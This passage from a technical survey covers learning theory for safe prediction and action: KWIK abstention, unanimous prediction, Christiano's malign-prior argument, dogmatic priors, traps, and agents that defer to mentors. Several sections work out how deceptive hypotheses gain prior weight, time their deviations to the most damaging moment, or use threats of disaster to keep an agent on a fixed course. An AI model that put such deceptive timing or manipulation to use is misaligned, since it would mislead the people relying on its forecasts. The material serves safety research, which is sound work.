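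| An adversary | No | Up to 999,999 queries |

In the last case, the hidden number is a million and the adversary asks whether it is greater than 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Each reply rules out only one candidate. If the questions are instead chosen at random, the learner needs to query an answer only if neither that question nor one nearer to the hidden number on the same side has come up before. The tenth-nearest question on one side has a one in ten chance of coming up before the nine nearer ones. The expected number of queries on each side is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only logarithmically.

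In this game, a learner that is forbidden to make errors therefore asks only rarely when the questions are random, but an adversary can make the number of times it asks grow linearly instead of logarithmically. In other cases, the learner can need to ask often even when the questions are random. In the collection where each hypothesis answers yes to one question, a learner that must be certain asks about half a million times on average if there are a million questions. Query by committee asks far less often because it accepts a small chance of error.

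The KWIK rule is attractive as a defence against deceptive hypotheses because it ignores weights. A true hypothesis with a prior weight of 2^(-100) can still stop the learner from answering by disagreeing with the others, so deceptive hypotheses can't make the learner accept a false answer. But if 999,999 deceptive hypotheses each deviate from the truth at a different step, the learner may have to ask 999,999 times. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up this problem in 2021.

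Knowing the structure of the problem can reduce the number of queries. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups, and a learner that memorized the outcome for each might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 380 ways to pick the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the KWIK learner asks at most 379 times. The halving algorithm would make at most eight mistakes.

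Noise makes certainty impossible, so the learner only has to be accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Li and colleagues' learner outputs "I don't know" for the first (1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ) tosses of a biased coin, which is enough to estimate its chance of heads this accurately. That is 1,060 tosses for an accuracy of 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, and about 26,500 for 1 point.

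### Trading mistakes for queries

Sayedi and colleagues asked how much less often a learner would need to say "I don't know" if it were allowed a few mistakes. Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. It counts how many remaining hypotheses give each answer. If fewer than 1,000 are in the minority, the learner gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

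Before the first mistake, every "I don't know" removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner can give that answer at most 1,000 times. If the learner makes a mistake, the minority was right, so fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survive. From then on it follows the KWIK rule and says "I don't know" fewer than 1,000 more times. The total is at most 2,000, and a version that adjusts the cutoff as it goes reduces this to about 1,400.

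In general, a learner with N hypotheses that is allowed k mistakes answers "don't know" at most (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)) times. The table gives the limits for a million hypotheses. For no mistakes it uses the exact limit, N − 1, and for 19 mistakes it uses the limit from the halving algorithm.

| Mistakes permitted | Limit on "don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
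| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try the floors in order from the bottom. With a second egg, which corresponds to a permitted mistake, you can take large steps until the first breaks and then use the second to check the floors in between. For 100 floors, this takes at most 14 drops.

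The formula covers every finite collection, so it can overstate how many "don't know" answers a particular one requires. For example, if each hypothesis answers yes to only one question, permitting one mistake removes the need for "don't know" answers. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines a quantity that gives, for any collection and any number of permitted mistakes, the lowest limit on mistakes and "don't know" answers combined that a learner can guarantee without randomizing.

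They also show that a guarantee of no errors can fail without realizability, that is, when the truth is not in the collection, even if the closest hypothesis is wrong about only one input. If the truth differs from some member of the collection on at most l inputs, then for some finite collections, any learner that says "I don't know" only a finite number of times can be forced to make at least l mistakes.

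A person could answer 2,000 queries but probably not 999,999, which is a reason to permit a mistake. However, the mistake happens when the truth is in a small minority, and a large group of deceptive hypotheses could cause this by deviating together when an error would do the most damage. Permitting a mistake therefore makes sense only if one would be tolerable at the worst possible moment.

### Checking unanimity with two hypotheses

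Keeping a list of every remaining hypothesis is impractical for most collections. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, found a case with infinitely many remaining hypotheses where checking two is enough.

Their program translates geography questions into database queries, and it answers only if every translation rule that fits the training data gives the same result. In the simplest version, each word contributes a fixed set of database terms. The training examples give the terms for a whole question without indicating which word contributed which. From "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the program can still work out "area of Ohio" by taking the terms for "cities in Ohio", subtracting those for "cities in Iowa" and adding those for "area of Iowa". Every rule that fits the three examples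 gives this answer, even if the rules disagree about individual words.

Each hypothesis here is a table of how many times each word contributes each term, and the training examples are linear equations that the table must satisfy. Khani and colleagues let the entries be fractions. This adds hypotheses, so it may cause unnecessary "don't know" answers but cannot cause errors. Any weighted average of two tables that fit the data now fits too, and the answer to a new question is a linear function of the table. If that answer varies among the tables that fit, the tables that give any particular answer form a slice of zero volume. Two suitably random tables would then agree with probability zero, so if they do agree, all the tables that fit agree.

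The guarantee holds even if the training questions are not typical of later ones. An adversary who chooses the training questions can make the program answer "I don't know" more often, but cannot make it give a wrong answer. The guarantee can also be extended to corrupted training answers if the maximum number of corruptions is known, but the program then answers "I don't know" more often and needs a slower check.

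Khani and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of 880 geography questions, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. They used pairs of adjacent words to capture some context. The program found the right terms for 70 per cent of the test questions and the complete query for 59 per cent, and it made no errors. The best existing system got about 91 per cent right but could not guarantee that any particular answer was correct. Real questions don't fully satisfy the method's assumptions, so the proof alone did not guarantee that the program would make no errors in this test. Khani and colleagues suggest that in critical applications a person could handle the questions the program declines.

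Linear structure also limits the number of queries. If table entries can be any real numbers, the program needs to query only when a question is not a linear combination of earlier ones, and each answer then supplies a new independent equation. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it makes at most 1,000 queries, even if an adversary picks the questions. The learner can avoid all errors with a modest number of queries because each one removes a whole dimension of possibilities instead of a single hypothesis.

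The same structure excludes hypotheses like *turn*, which predicted correctly for three minutes and then failed. A word contributes the same terms in every question, so a hypothesis that fits the earlier examples cannot deviate on a question that combines them. Arbitrary computer programs are not constrained in this way, so two programs drawn at random may agree on a false answer while the true program is left out of the sample because it has little weight. Ensembles of neural networks have a similar problem.

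## 2016: how a deceptive hypothesis gains weight and spends it

A true hypothesis with little weight is a problem when false hypotheses that predict equally well have more weight. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that we should expect this from Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours hypotheses with short programs. He thought that if somebody used the prior to make an important decision, most of the weight might be on short programs that contain whole civilizations, whose members predict our data in order to influence us.

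### Agents inside short programs

Suppose a computer has to predict the next bits in a stream from a camera. One true hypothesis is a program that simulates the universe from its beginning and reads off what the camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to specify one planet, one device on it and the way that device turns light into bits. Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, calls this extra part the bridge rule and thinks it probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

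Christiano's rival program simulates another universe with very simple laws. If it runs long enough, intelligent life will probably appear there and spread. The inhabitants may work out their physics, notice how simple it is, and conclude that their universe has a lot of weight in the universal prior. Some of them may then want to influence whoever uses that prior. They choose a place in their universe where a short program could read bits, and they write predictions of our camera's data there. The predictions are accurate until we face a decision they care about.

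Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument with rough numbers. His example of a simple universe is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He estimates six bytes for the rules, eight for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and two for an instruction about which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. Singling out one important decision, made with one version of the prior, might take a megabyte.

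These figures are guesses, and nobody has shown that an eight-by-eight pattern of cells can produce intelligent life. They also cover only the universe, whose inhabitants could predict many other data streams. A hypothesis that divides its probability among a million streams loses 20 bits on each.

To show why a roundabout program can be the shortest, Xu imagines a version of Python in which you have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with the command for executing quoted text. If this language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

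### Where the advantage might come from

For the argument to work, the civilization's program must have more prior weight than the honest program that predicts our data equally well. Part of the advantage could come from the bridge rule. A camera is wherever its owners happened to put it, but agents who understand their own physics can write their message in a place that a short program can specify. In the Game of Life, they might use cells near the starting pattern. They can also write the message in many places at once.

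The agents can also ignore data that nobody uses for anything important. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough. If the agents predict only the data used for those decisions, they can give each of those data streams a thousand times as much probability, a gain of ten bits. An honest program that simulates physics and picks out a camera does not favor important data in this way.

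Another possible source of weight is a better prior. Each programming language gives a different universal prior, although Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that these priors converge with more data. Agents can concentrate on users whose language happens to give the agents' own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would use such a language, which adds 20 to 30 bits. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant argued more generally that agents can replace our crude prior with a better one and so find the truth sooner. Cohen asked whether a second deceptive hypothesis would then overtake the first in the same way, and whether a third would overtake the second. The participant saw no reason for this to happen twice, because the first hypothesis has already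 corrected the prior.

On Xu's figures, selecting for important decisions and for the right language gives an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, before subtracting anything for the agents' universe or for the chance that they don't try. Christiano thinks the second subtraction is small. In a 2021 retelling, he imagines a civilization that tries with a probability of only 1 per cent, which reduces the hypothesis's weight by 7 bits.

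Cohen objects that an honest program could favour important decisions too, without simulating a civilization. Christiano replies that such a program would have to contain a description of the universal prior, which he expects to be much longer than a description of a simple universe whose inhabitants discover the prior. Cohen thinks the program that simulates the inhabitants needs the same extra length. Much of the dispute depends on which program is shorter, which nobody knows how to calculate.

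### Objections and replies

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program specifies a universe, and the agents in it decide to deceive for reasons of their own, so the deception needs no extra code. Cohen raises a subtler objection, that a deceptive hypothesis must work out the truth at some point, and the part of its computation that does this should be a shorter hypothesis on its own. But part of a computation can take more bits to write down than the whole. A short program can search for a long one and then run it, just as the instruction "list the first million primes" is much shorter than the list.

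Cohen (2021), in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, doubts that the agents could control what their program outputs. In his model, the program writes its output on a tape that nothing in the simulated universe can observe. If 80 instructions govern the writing and each has three equally likely forms, the agents face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which they can't reduce by being clever. They can infer only that their output has matched somebody's data so far. Cohen thinks they would do best to carry on as normal, especially since a deviation might end the simulation they live in.

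Christiano answers that the honest program has a similar problem, because very few output rules read a particular camera. He thinks many more read something an advanced civilization could control, such as the highest-energy events in its universe or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. He points out that only the comparison matters, so 127 bits of uncertainty isn't decisive by itself. But he doesn't calculate either number, and Cohen's doubt about whether rational agents would act on such poor information remains.

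Simulating other universes may take more resources than the influence is worth to the agents. Xu thinks a civilization with enough computing power might still find it worthwhile, since it could influence many universes with the same fixed amount of resources. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the argument works only if understanding a prior well enough to control it is much easier than using it. A commenter replied that such differences in difficulty are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. A prior that penalizes long running times might reduce the agents' weight, because their program has to simulate the whole history of their civilization first. Xu expects this to help, but not to exclude a universe where intelligent life develops quickly.

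Civilizations with opposed aims might also cancel each other out. But Xu points out that if a hundred of them had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, and they would rarely interfere with one another. One civilization could also have most of the weight, because each extra bit of program length halves a civilization's weight.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he no longer thinks the argument is simply mistaken. Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that its user is a computer or a brain. Under this prior, observations from inside a star are a serious possibility, so an honest program has to use bits to place the observer somewhere intelligent. A civilization that simulates only decision makers gets much of that information without using extra bits. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because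 the other universe would have to be simple, develop life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about worlds they can never visit.

The argument may not depend on Solomonoff's prior. Matolcsi (2024) claims in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part that uses it. Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, expects the problem to affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

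Another reviewer of Xu's essay argued from the error bounds that agents who keep making false predictions must lose their influence, because in the long run no computable predictor does better than the mixture. A commenter answered that the agents could wait for decisions where no correction arrives in time. Both are right, and the update rule determines how much influence the agents can exert before they lose it.

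### A budget of twenty bits

Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(-120) and a deceptive one has 2^(-100). The deceptive hypothesis starts with 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the true one, and this ratio stays the same as long as both predict equally well. As the data rule out other hypotheses, these two end up with nearly all the weight, of which the true hypothesis has about one part in a million.

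For simplicity, assume the true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to every outcome that occurs. If the deceptive hypothesis assigns the actual outcome probability q, the update multiplies its odds relative to the true hypothesis by q, so its lead shrinks by log2(1/q) bits. The two hypotheses have equal weight once the deceptive one has lost 20 bits. The table shows some ways this can happen.

| Probability it gives to the false outcome | Bits lost each time | Deviations until roughly level | Its posterior weight afterwards |
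|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9999% | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 6.6 | 3 | 51% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 6 | 51% |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 131 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.014 | 1,379 | 50% |

The mixture's forecast is at first almost identical to the deceptive hypothesis's. In the first row, it gives the false outcome a probability of 99.9998 per cent. If the deceptive hypothesis were completely certain, it would do about as much damage but lose all its weight at once.

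With even-odds deviations, the decline is slow at first.

| Even-odds deviations so far | Odds against the truth | Deceptive hypothesis's posterior weight | Mixture's probability for the next false outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 15 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| 19 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
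| 25 | 1 to 32 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

After ten deviations, the hypothesis has used half its lead, but its posterior weight has fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point. Someone monitoring the weights would see little sign of trouble until the lead was almost gone.

The number of wrong actions depends on how the learner uses its forecasts. A learner that always chooses the likelier outcome can make up to 20 wrong choices, because each adds at least one bit to the mixture's log loss, which is limited to 20 bits. It reaches 20 when the deceptive hypothesis keeps the false outcome just ahead each time. A learner that instead acts on a random draw from its forecast, and then sees the right answer, takes about one false action if the deceptive hypothesis deviates once with near certainty, and about ten if the deviations are at even odds. However the deviations are arranged, the expected number is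 at most 13.9, which is 20 bits expressed in nats.

Such a learner is no more likely to avoid error altogether when the deviations are spread out. Its chance of drawing the right action every time equals the probability that the mixture gives to the whole true sequence. By the time the true hypothesis has as much weight as the deceptive one, this probability is about two in a million for every row of the first table. Even if each of 1,379 forecasts is wrong by only one percentage point, the learner will almost certainly take at least one false action.

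### Why the deceptive hypothesis's own weight is the wrong measure

The truth's prior weight of 2^(-120) limits the mixture's extra log loss to 120 bits. By the time the truth and the deceptive hypothesis have nearly all the weight, the mixture has already incurred about 100 of those bits while the data ruled out the other hypotheses. The deceptive hypothesis can therefore add at most about 20 more bits.

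The deceptive hypothesis's advantage over the truth limits how far it can deviate, so its prior weight of 2^(-100) does not by itself cap the damage at 100 bits. With that weight fixed, it would start 900 bits ahead if the truth's prior weight were 2^(-1000), but ten bits behind if the truth's were 2^(-90).

A deceptive hypothesis that starts behind the truth can overtake it only by luck. When it is ten bits behind, by Ville's inequality its chance of ever catching up is at most 2^(-10), or about one in a thousand. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the hypothesis predicts each toss with certainty. Each correct prediction doubles its odds relative to the truth, so it catches up only if its first ten predictions are all correct, which has a probability of exactly one in 1,024. If the true hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty, the deceptive one can never catch up.

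A deceptive hypothesis still has a little influence while the odds are against it. At odds of 1 to 1,024, its confident false prediction raises the mixture's probability for the false outcome to about a tenth of a per cent. That is harmless for most purposes but may be too much if the outcome is a disaster.

### Many deceptive hypotheses

Suppose the single deceptive hypothesis is replaced by about a million, each with the same prior weight as the truth, 2^(-120). Their total weight is again 2^(-100). The mixture's forecast depends only on how much weight supports each outcome, so if the deceptive hypotheses all deviate together, the forecast is the same as before, and one confident false prediction eliminates all of them.

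They can also imitate the even-odds deviations without any of them being uncertain. Half of them deviate while the other half predict correctly, so the mixture's forecast is close to 50/50. The update eliminates the half that deviated. Half of the survivors then deviate at the next opportunity, and so on. After 20 rounds, one deceptive hypothesis remains, with the same weight as the truth.

If each deceptive hypothesis deviates alone at a different step, the mixture does much better. At the first deviation, it gives the false outcome a probability of about one in a million, because all the other hypotheses still predict correctly. That probability rises to 10 per cent when nine deceptive hypotheses are left and to 50 per cent when one is left. A learner that draws its actions from the forecast would take an average of about 13 false actions over a million deviations, but an average of less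 than one during the first half million. A learner that relies on the single heaviest hypothesis, or asks a human about every disagreement, does not get this protection from the other hypotheses.

Agents can't replenish their weight by starting new simulations, because a Bayesian mixture treats each simulation as a separate hypothesis and the prior already counts them all, including those started later. Wei Dai argues otherwise in a comment that Wyeth quotes. He imagines a civilization that runs a trillion simulations of our world and interferes with them at crucial moments. It later stops the simulations it has interfered with and starts fresh ones that match our history so far, so he argues that their combined weight doesn't fall relative to the real world's. Fresh simulations can prolong the threat for a long time, but only if each deviation uses a small part of the total weight.

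### Small shifts in a random world

Suppose the true chance of some event is 50 per cent at every step, and the deceptive hypothesis again has a lead of 20 bits. The table shows how long that lead lasts, on average, if the hypothesis always exaggerates the chance by the same amount. The last column multiplies the number of steps by the size of the shift, which gives roughly how many extra times a learner would choose the event if it drew its actions from the forecast.

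| Forecast (true chance 50%) | Steps until the lead is gone | Extra occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 679 | 68 |
| 51% | 69,300 | 693 |
| 50.1% | 6.9 million | 6,900 |

For small shifts, the number of bits of lead lost grows with the square of the shift. A shift one tenth the size therefore makes the lead last a hundred times longer and produces ten times as many extra occurrences in total. When the true hypothesis predicted every outcome with certainty, the expected number of false actions could not exceed 13.9. The number of extra occurrences has no such limit here, because the lead limits the sum of the squared shifts but not the sum of the shifts. This matters if small biases add up to something harmful, as they might in thousands of similar loan decisions, but not if they disappear among the random variation.

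### One error at the wrong moment

A civilization that wanted to change one decision would not need thousands of small shifts. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use the universal prior to predict what somebody in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Because they want the prediction to avoid waiting, they may act on it long before the right answer could correct the weights.

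For a single prediction of this kind, reducing the deceptive hypothesis's lead helps very little at first. If the hypothesis deviates with complete certainty, the mixture gives the false outcome a probability of 99.9999 per cent when the hypothesis leads by 20 bits, 99.2 per cent when it leads by seven, and 50 per cent when it has no lead. The probability falls below 1 per cent only when the truth starts seven bits ahead, and to about one in a million when it starts 20 bits ahead. If one false prediction could cause a catastrophe, a small bound on total error is therefore not enough. The truth must start well ahead, or the decision about when it is safe to act must rest on something other than the mixture's forecast.

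## 2015 to 2020: agents whose actions decide what they observe

An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a weather forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast. If the agent never tries an action, a hypothesis can make wrong predictions about that action forever without losing any weight.

### Predictions that nobody tests

When an agent uses a mixture to choose its actions, each hypothesis in the mixture predicts the next observation from the history and the action just taken. The mixture's expected total error along the agent's path is still at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, regardless of how the agent chooses its actions. But this bound covers only predictions of what follows the actions the agent actually took.

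Suppose a machine has two buttons. Green pays 0.5 per press and red pays 0.9. A false hypothesis correctly predicts what green pays but predicts that pressing red will break the machine so that it never pays again. If the false hypothesis has 45 per cent of the weight and the true one has the rest, the agent expects pressing red to pay an average of 0.55 × 0.9, or just under 0.5. It therefore keeps pressing green, and the false hypothesis still has 45 per cent of the weight after a million presses.

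In the previous section, a deceptive hypothesis 20 bits ahead of the truth could make about 20 deviations at even odds before losing its lead. Deviations about actions that the agent never takes don't reduce its lead, so the hypothesis can make any number of them.

### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior that makes an agent expect bad outcomes unless it follows one fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions). The agent is AIXI, Hutter's idealized design, which plans with a Solomonoff-style mixture over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and count for less the later they come. A policy's value is the weighted average of its expected rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

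Take any computable policy π and the ordinary mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then form a new mixture,

ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so their shares of the belief stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). A departure from π is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1+ε) overall. If following π is worth more than ε, the agent follows π.

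With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any departure leads to hell, and it will stick to any policy worth more than 0.01. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and π gets every third bit right. The agent then gets a third of the bits right forever, though tossing a coin would get half. Its mixture may eventually predict the sequence perfectly, but the agent believes that acting on those predictions would lead to hell. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this, because once it knows that π's next guess is wrong, it knows that following π would earn it nothing.

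Switching to another programming language adds only a constant to the error bound for prediction. The dogmatic prior is a switch of this kind. With ε at 0.01, it divides the weight of each original hypothesis by at most 101, which adds less than seven bits to the bound. Yet it can turn the best possible agent into one of the worst, so Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable guarantee exists for AIXI's behaviour. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof beyond AIXI to collections that don't include the mixture itself. It does this by giving each environment a copy that punishes departures from π and weighting the copies much more heavily than the originals.

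Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, and nothing in their construction has aims. But agents inside a deceptive hypothesis could use the same method to keep someone on a particular course. They would have to predict accurately along that course and threaten disaster everywhere else, but they would never have to carry out the threat as long as the person stayed on course.

### Traps

Pressing red once would show whether it breaks the machine, but this is a good idea only if the agent can recover from a bad result. A trap is a state from which no later action can recover what the agent has lost.

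*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example. The agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes *b*, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. A second environment is the same except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no information to guide its first action. If it chooses *a* with probability p, it expects to lose a share 1 − p of everything it could have earned in the first environment and a share p in the second. At least one of these shares is a half or more, so over a million rounds no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below about 500,000.

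Learning theorists call this loss "regret", the difference between the reward the best policy would get and the reward the agent gets. They usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, which a trap makes impossible. Kosoy describes two common ways around the problem. Some theorems assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either restart the environment after each one or compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. Under that comparison, an agent already caught in a trap has no further regret. Kosoy adds that algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

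More sophisticated exploration does not help. An agent is called asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent must keep exploring, so that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses all recognizable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

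An agent can therefore remain under the influence of a false hypothesis if it explores too little, but it will eventually enter a trap if it explores enough to refute every false hypothesis. Cohen, Catt and Hutter address this with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops handing over control. In a simple simulated world with traps, it outperformed both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

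### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy had been working on a similar idea since 2017. Her agent can delegate any action to an advisor, then watch what the advisor does and what happens. The agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes the environment and the advisor, including the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state.

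The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and plans to act optimally under it. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis assigns zero probability to the advisor taking that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise it acts. It then updates the weights and permanently discards every hypothesis whose weight is below a cutoff η. If it has discarded the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

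In the two-environment example, action *a* is safe under one hypothesis and the advisor always takes it. The same is true of *b* under the other hypothesis. Whichever action the agent plans, there is a hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The advisor's action eliminates the false hypothesis, and the agent then acts alone, having delegated once without any loss.

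This works only if the advisor is what Kosoy calls ε-sane. First, in every state, the advisor never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. Second, it takes some long-run optimal action with probability above ε. It may otherwise choose badly. If there are no traps, an advisor that picks actions at random can qualify, so an agent that always delegated could do poorly.

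A deceptive hypothesis can make this agent take a fatal action only if the agent has discarded the true hypothesis, which assigns zero probability to the advisor taking that action. Kosoy bounds the probability of discarding the true hypothesis by η(N − 1). A false hypothesis with a weight above η can still force the agent to delegate.

Each delegation provides at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and at most ln N nats can be gained, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). For ten hypotheses, an ε of 0.1 and about a 1 per cent chance of discarding the truth, the proof's figures give a limit of roughly 60,000 delegations. For a thousand hypotheses and the same risk, η has to be a hundred times smaller, and the limit rises to about 18 million. The KWIK learner would ask at most nine times with ten hypotheses and 999 times with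 a thousand, but it assumes deterministic answers. Kosoy's advisor behaves randomly, so a single action may reveal very little about what the advisor would never do.

Her main result bounds regret over long horizons. If the agent discounts later rewards so that effectively only the next t rounds count, its total regret is at most of order t^(3/4), and it delegates on the order of t^(1/4) times. When t grows from ten thousand to a hundred million, the bound on total regret grows a thousandfold, so the bound on loss per round falls to a tenth, and delegations increase tenfold. The designer has to fix t in advance, because η and the length of the intervals depend on it.

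The number of hypotheses, N, matters much more here than in prediction. The regret bound grows roughly with N^(3/2), so doubling N requires a horizon about 64 times as long to keep the same bound on loss per round. For a mixture that only predicts, doubling N adds one bit to the loss bound. The theorem also applies only when there are finitely many states and actions. Bounds that allow irreversible errors in broader settings began to appear in 2024.

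### When only the advisor sees the reward

Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), addresses a harder problem, in which the agent doesn't observe rewards and must infer what is good from the advisor's choices. It covers general environments, whose behaviour may depend on the whole history, and a countably infinite list of hypotheses. But it requires far more of the advisor, whose most probable action must be the best one, with worse actions correspondingly unlikely. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from later that year, lets the agent observe rewards and so needs only an advisor who avoids catastrophe and sometimes chooses well.

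*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* gives a form of the inverse version's theorem that requires b, a measure of the advisor's rationality, to grow faster than t^(2/3). A commenter on the original post explained the exponent by assuming that each action of the advisor loses about 1/b of the value the agent could obtain over its life. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose less than t^(−1/x)/b by doing so. Over t rounds, these losses add up to about t^(1−1/x)/b. The agent delegates about t^(2/x) times, losing about t^(2/x)/b in total. Setting x to 3 makes the two losses equal, at t^(2/3)/b each, so the total loss vanishes only if b grows faster than t^(2/3).

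For a horizon of a million rounds, each of the advisor's actions must therefore lose, on average, well under one ten-thousandth of everything the agent could gain. An advisor whose mistakes affect only the next reward easily meets this standard. An advisor who might fall into a trap has to become more careful as the horizon grows, because a trap can take away nearly all the agent could gain.

The advisor may also become unreliable if someone tampers with the channel or the agent manipulates the advisor. Both versions can handle this, assuming the advisor would never take a step that leads to such a state. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, adds that the protection from traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

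Kosoy expected the inverse version to offer some defence against what she calls acausal attack, in which agents inside a hypothesis try to gain influence, as in Christiano's argument. The agent approaches optimal behaviour from any prior that gives the truth some weight, but the prior affects how long this takes. She left for future work how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

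### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use an agent's avoidance of untried actions to make it safe. Their agent forms a "top set" of world models by adding them in order of posterior weight, highest first, until the set holds more than a fraction β of the total weight. It calculates each plan's expected reward under every model in the top set, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest.

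Such an agent would hardly explore, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates what the modelled mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

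The proof of the safety theorem takes any event E that has not happened yet and constructs a twin of the true world. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior relies on the same trick, but here the threat of zero reward deters the agent from causing E.

While E has not happened, the twin and the truth give the same predictions, so the ratio between their weights stays fixed. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the twin's posterior weight ever falls to 1 − β or below is at most 1 − β divided by the twin's prior weight. As long as the weight stays above that level, the twin must be in the top set, because the models outside the set hold less than 1 − β between them. Any plan that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan, or defers if no plan is better.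 Hence

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(twin).

Nobody needs to describe E in advance or recognize it when it happens, so E could be a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. The collection of world models must contain the twin. It does if it includes every model computable within certain limits of time and memory, and if checking for E also fits within those limits.

The required β can be extreme. Suppose again that the truth has a prior weight of 2^(-120), a deceptive hypothesis has 2^(-100), and E takes 20 bits to describe, so the twin has 2^(-140). The table shows how much of its belief the agent can leave out of the top set while keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent.

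| Starting point | Truth's weight | Twin's weight | Largest share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 2^(-120) | 2^(-140) | 7 × 10^(-45) |
| After long training by the mentor, with the deceptive hypothesis intact | about 2^(-20) | about 2^(-40) | 9 × 10^(-15) |
| After the same training, with no deceptive hypothesis | nearly 1 | about 2^(-20) | 1 × 10^(-8) |

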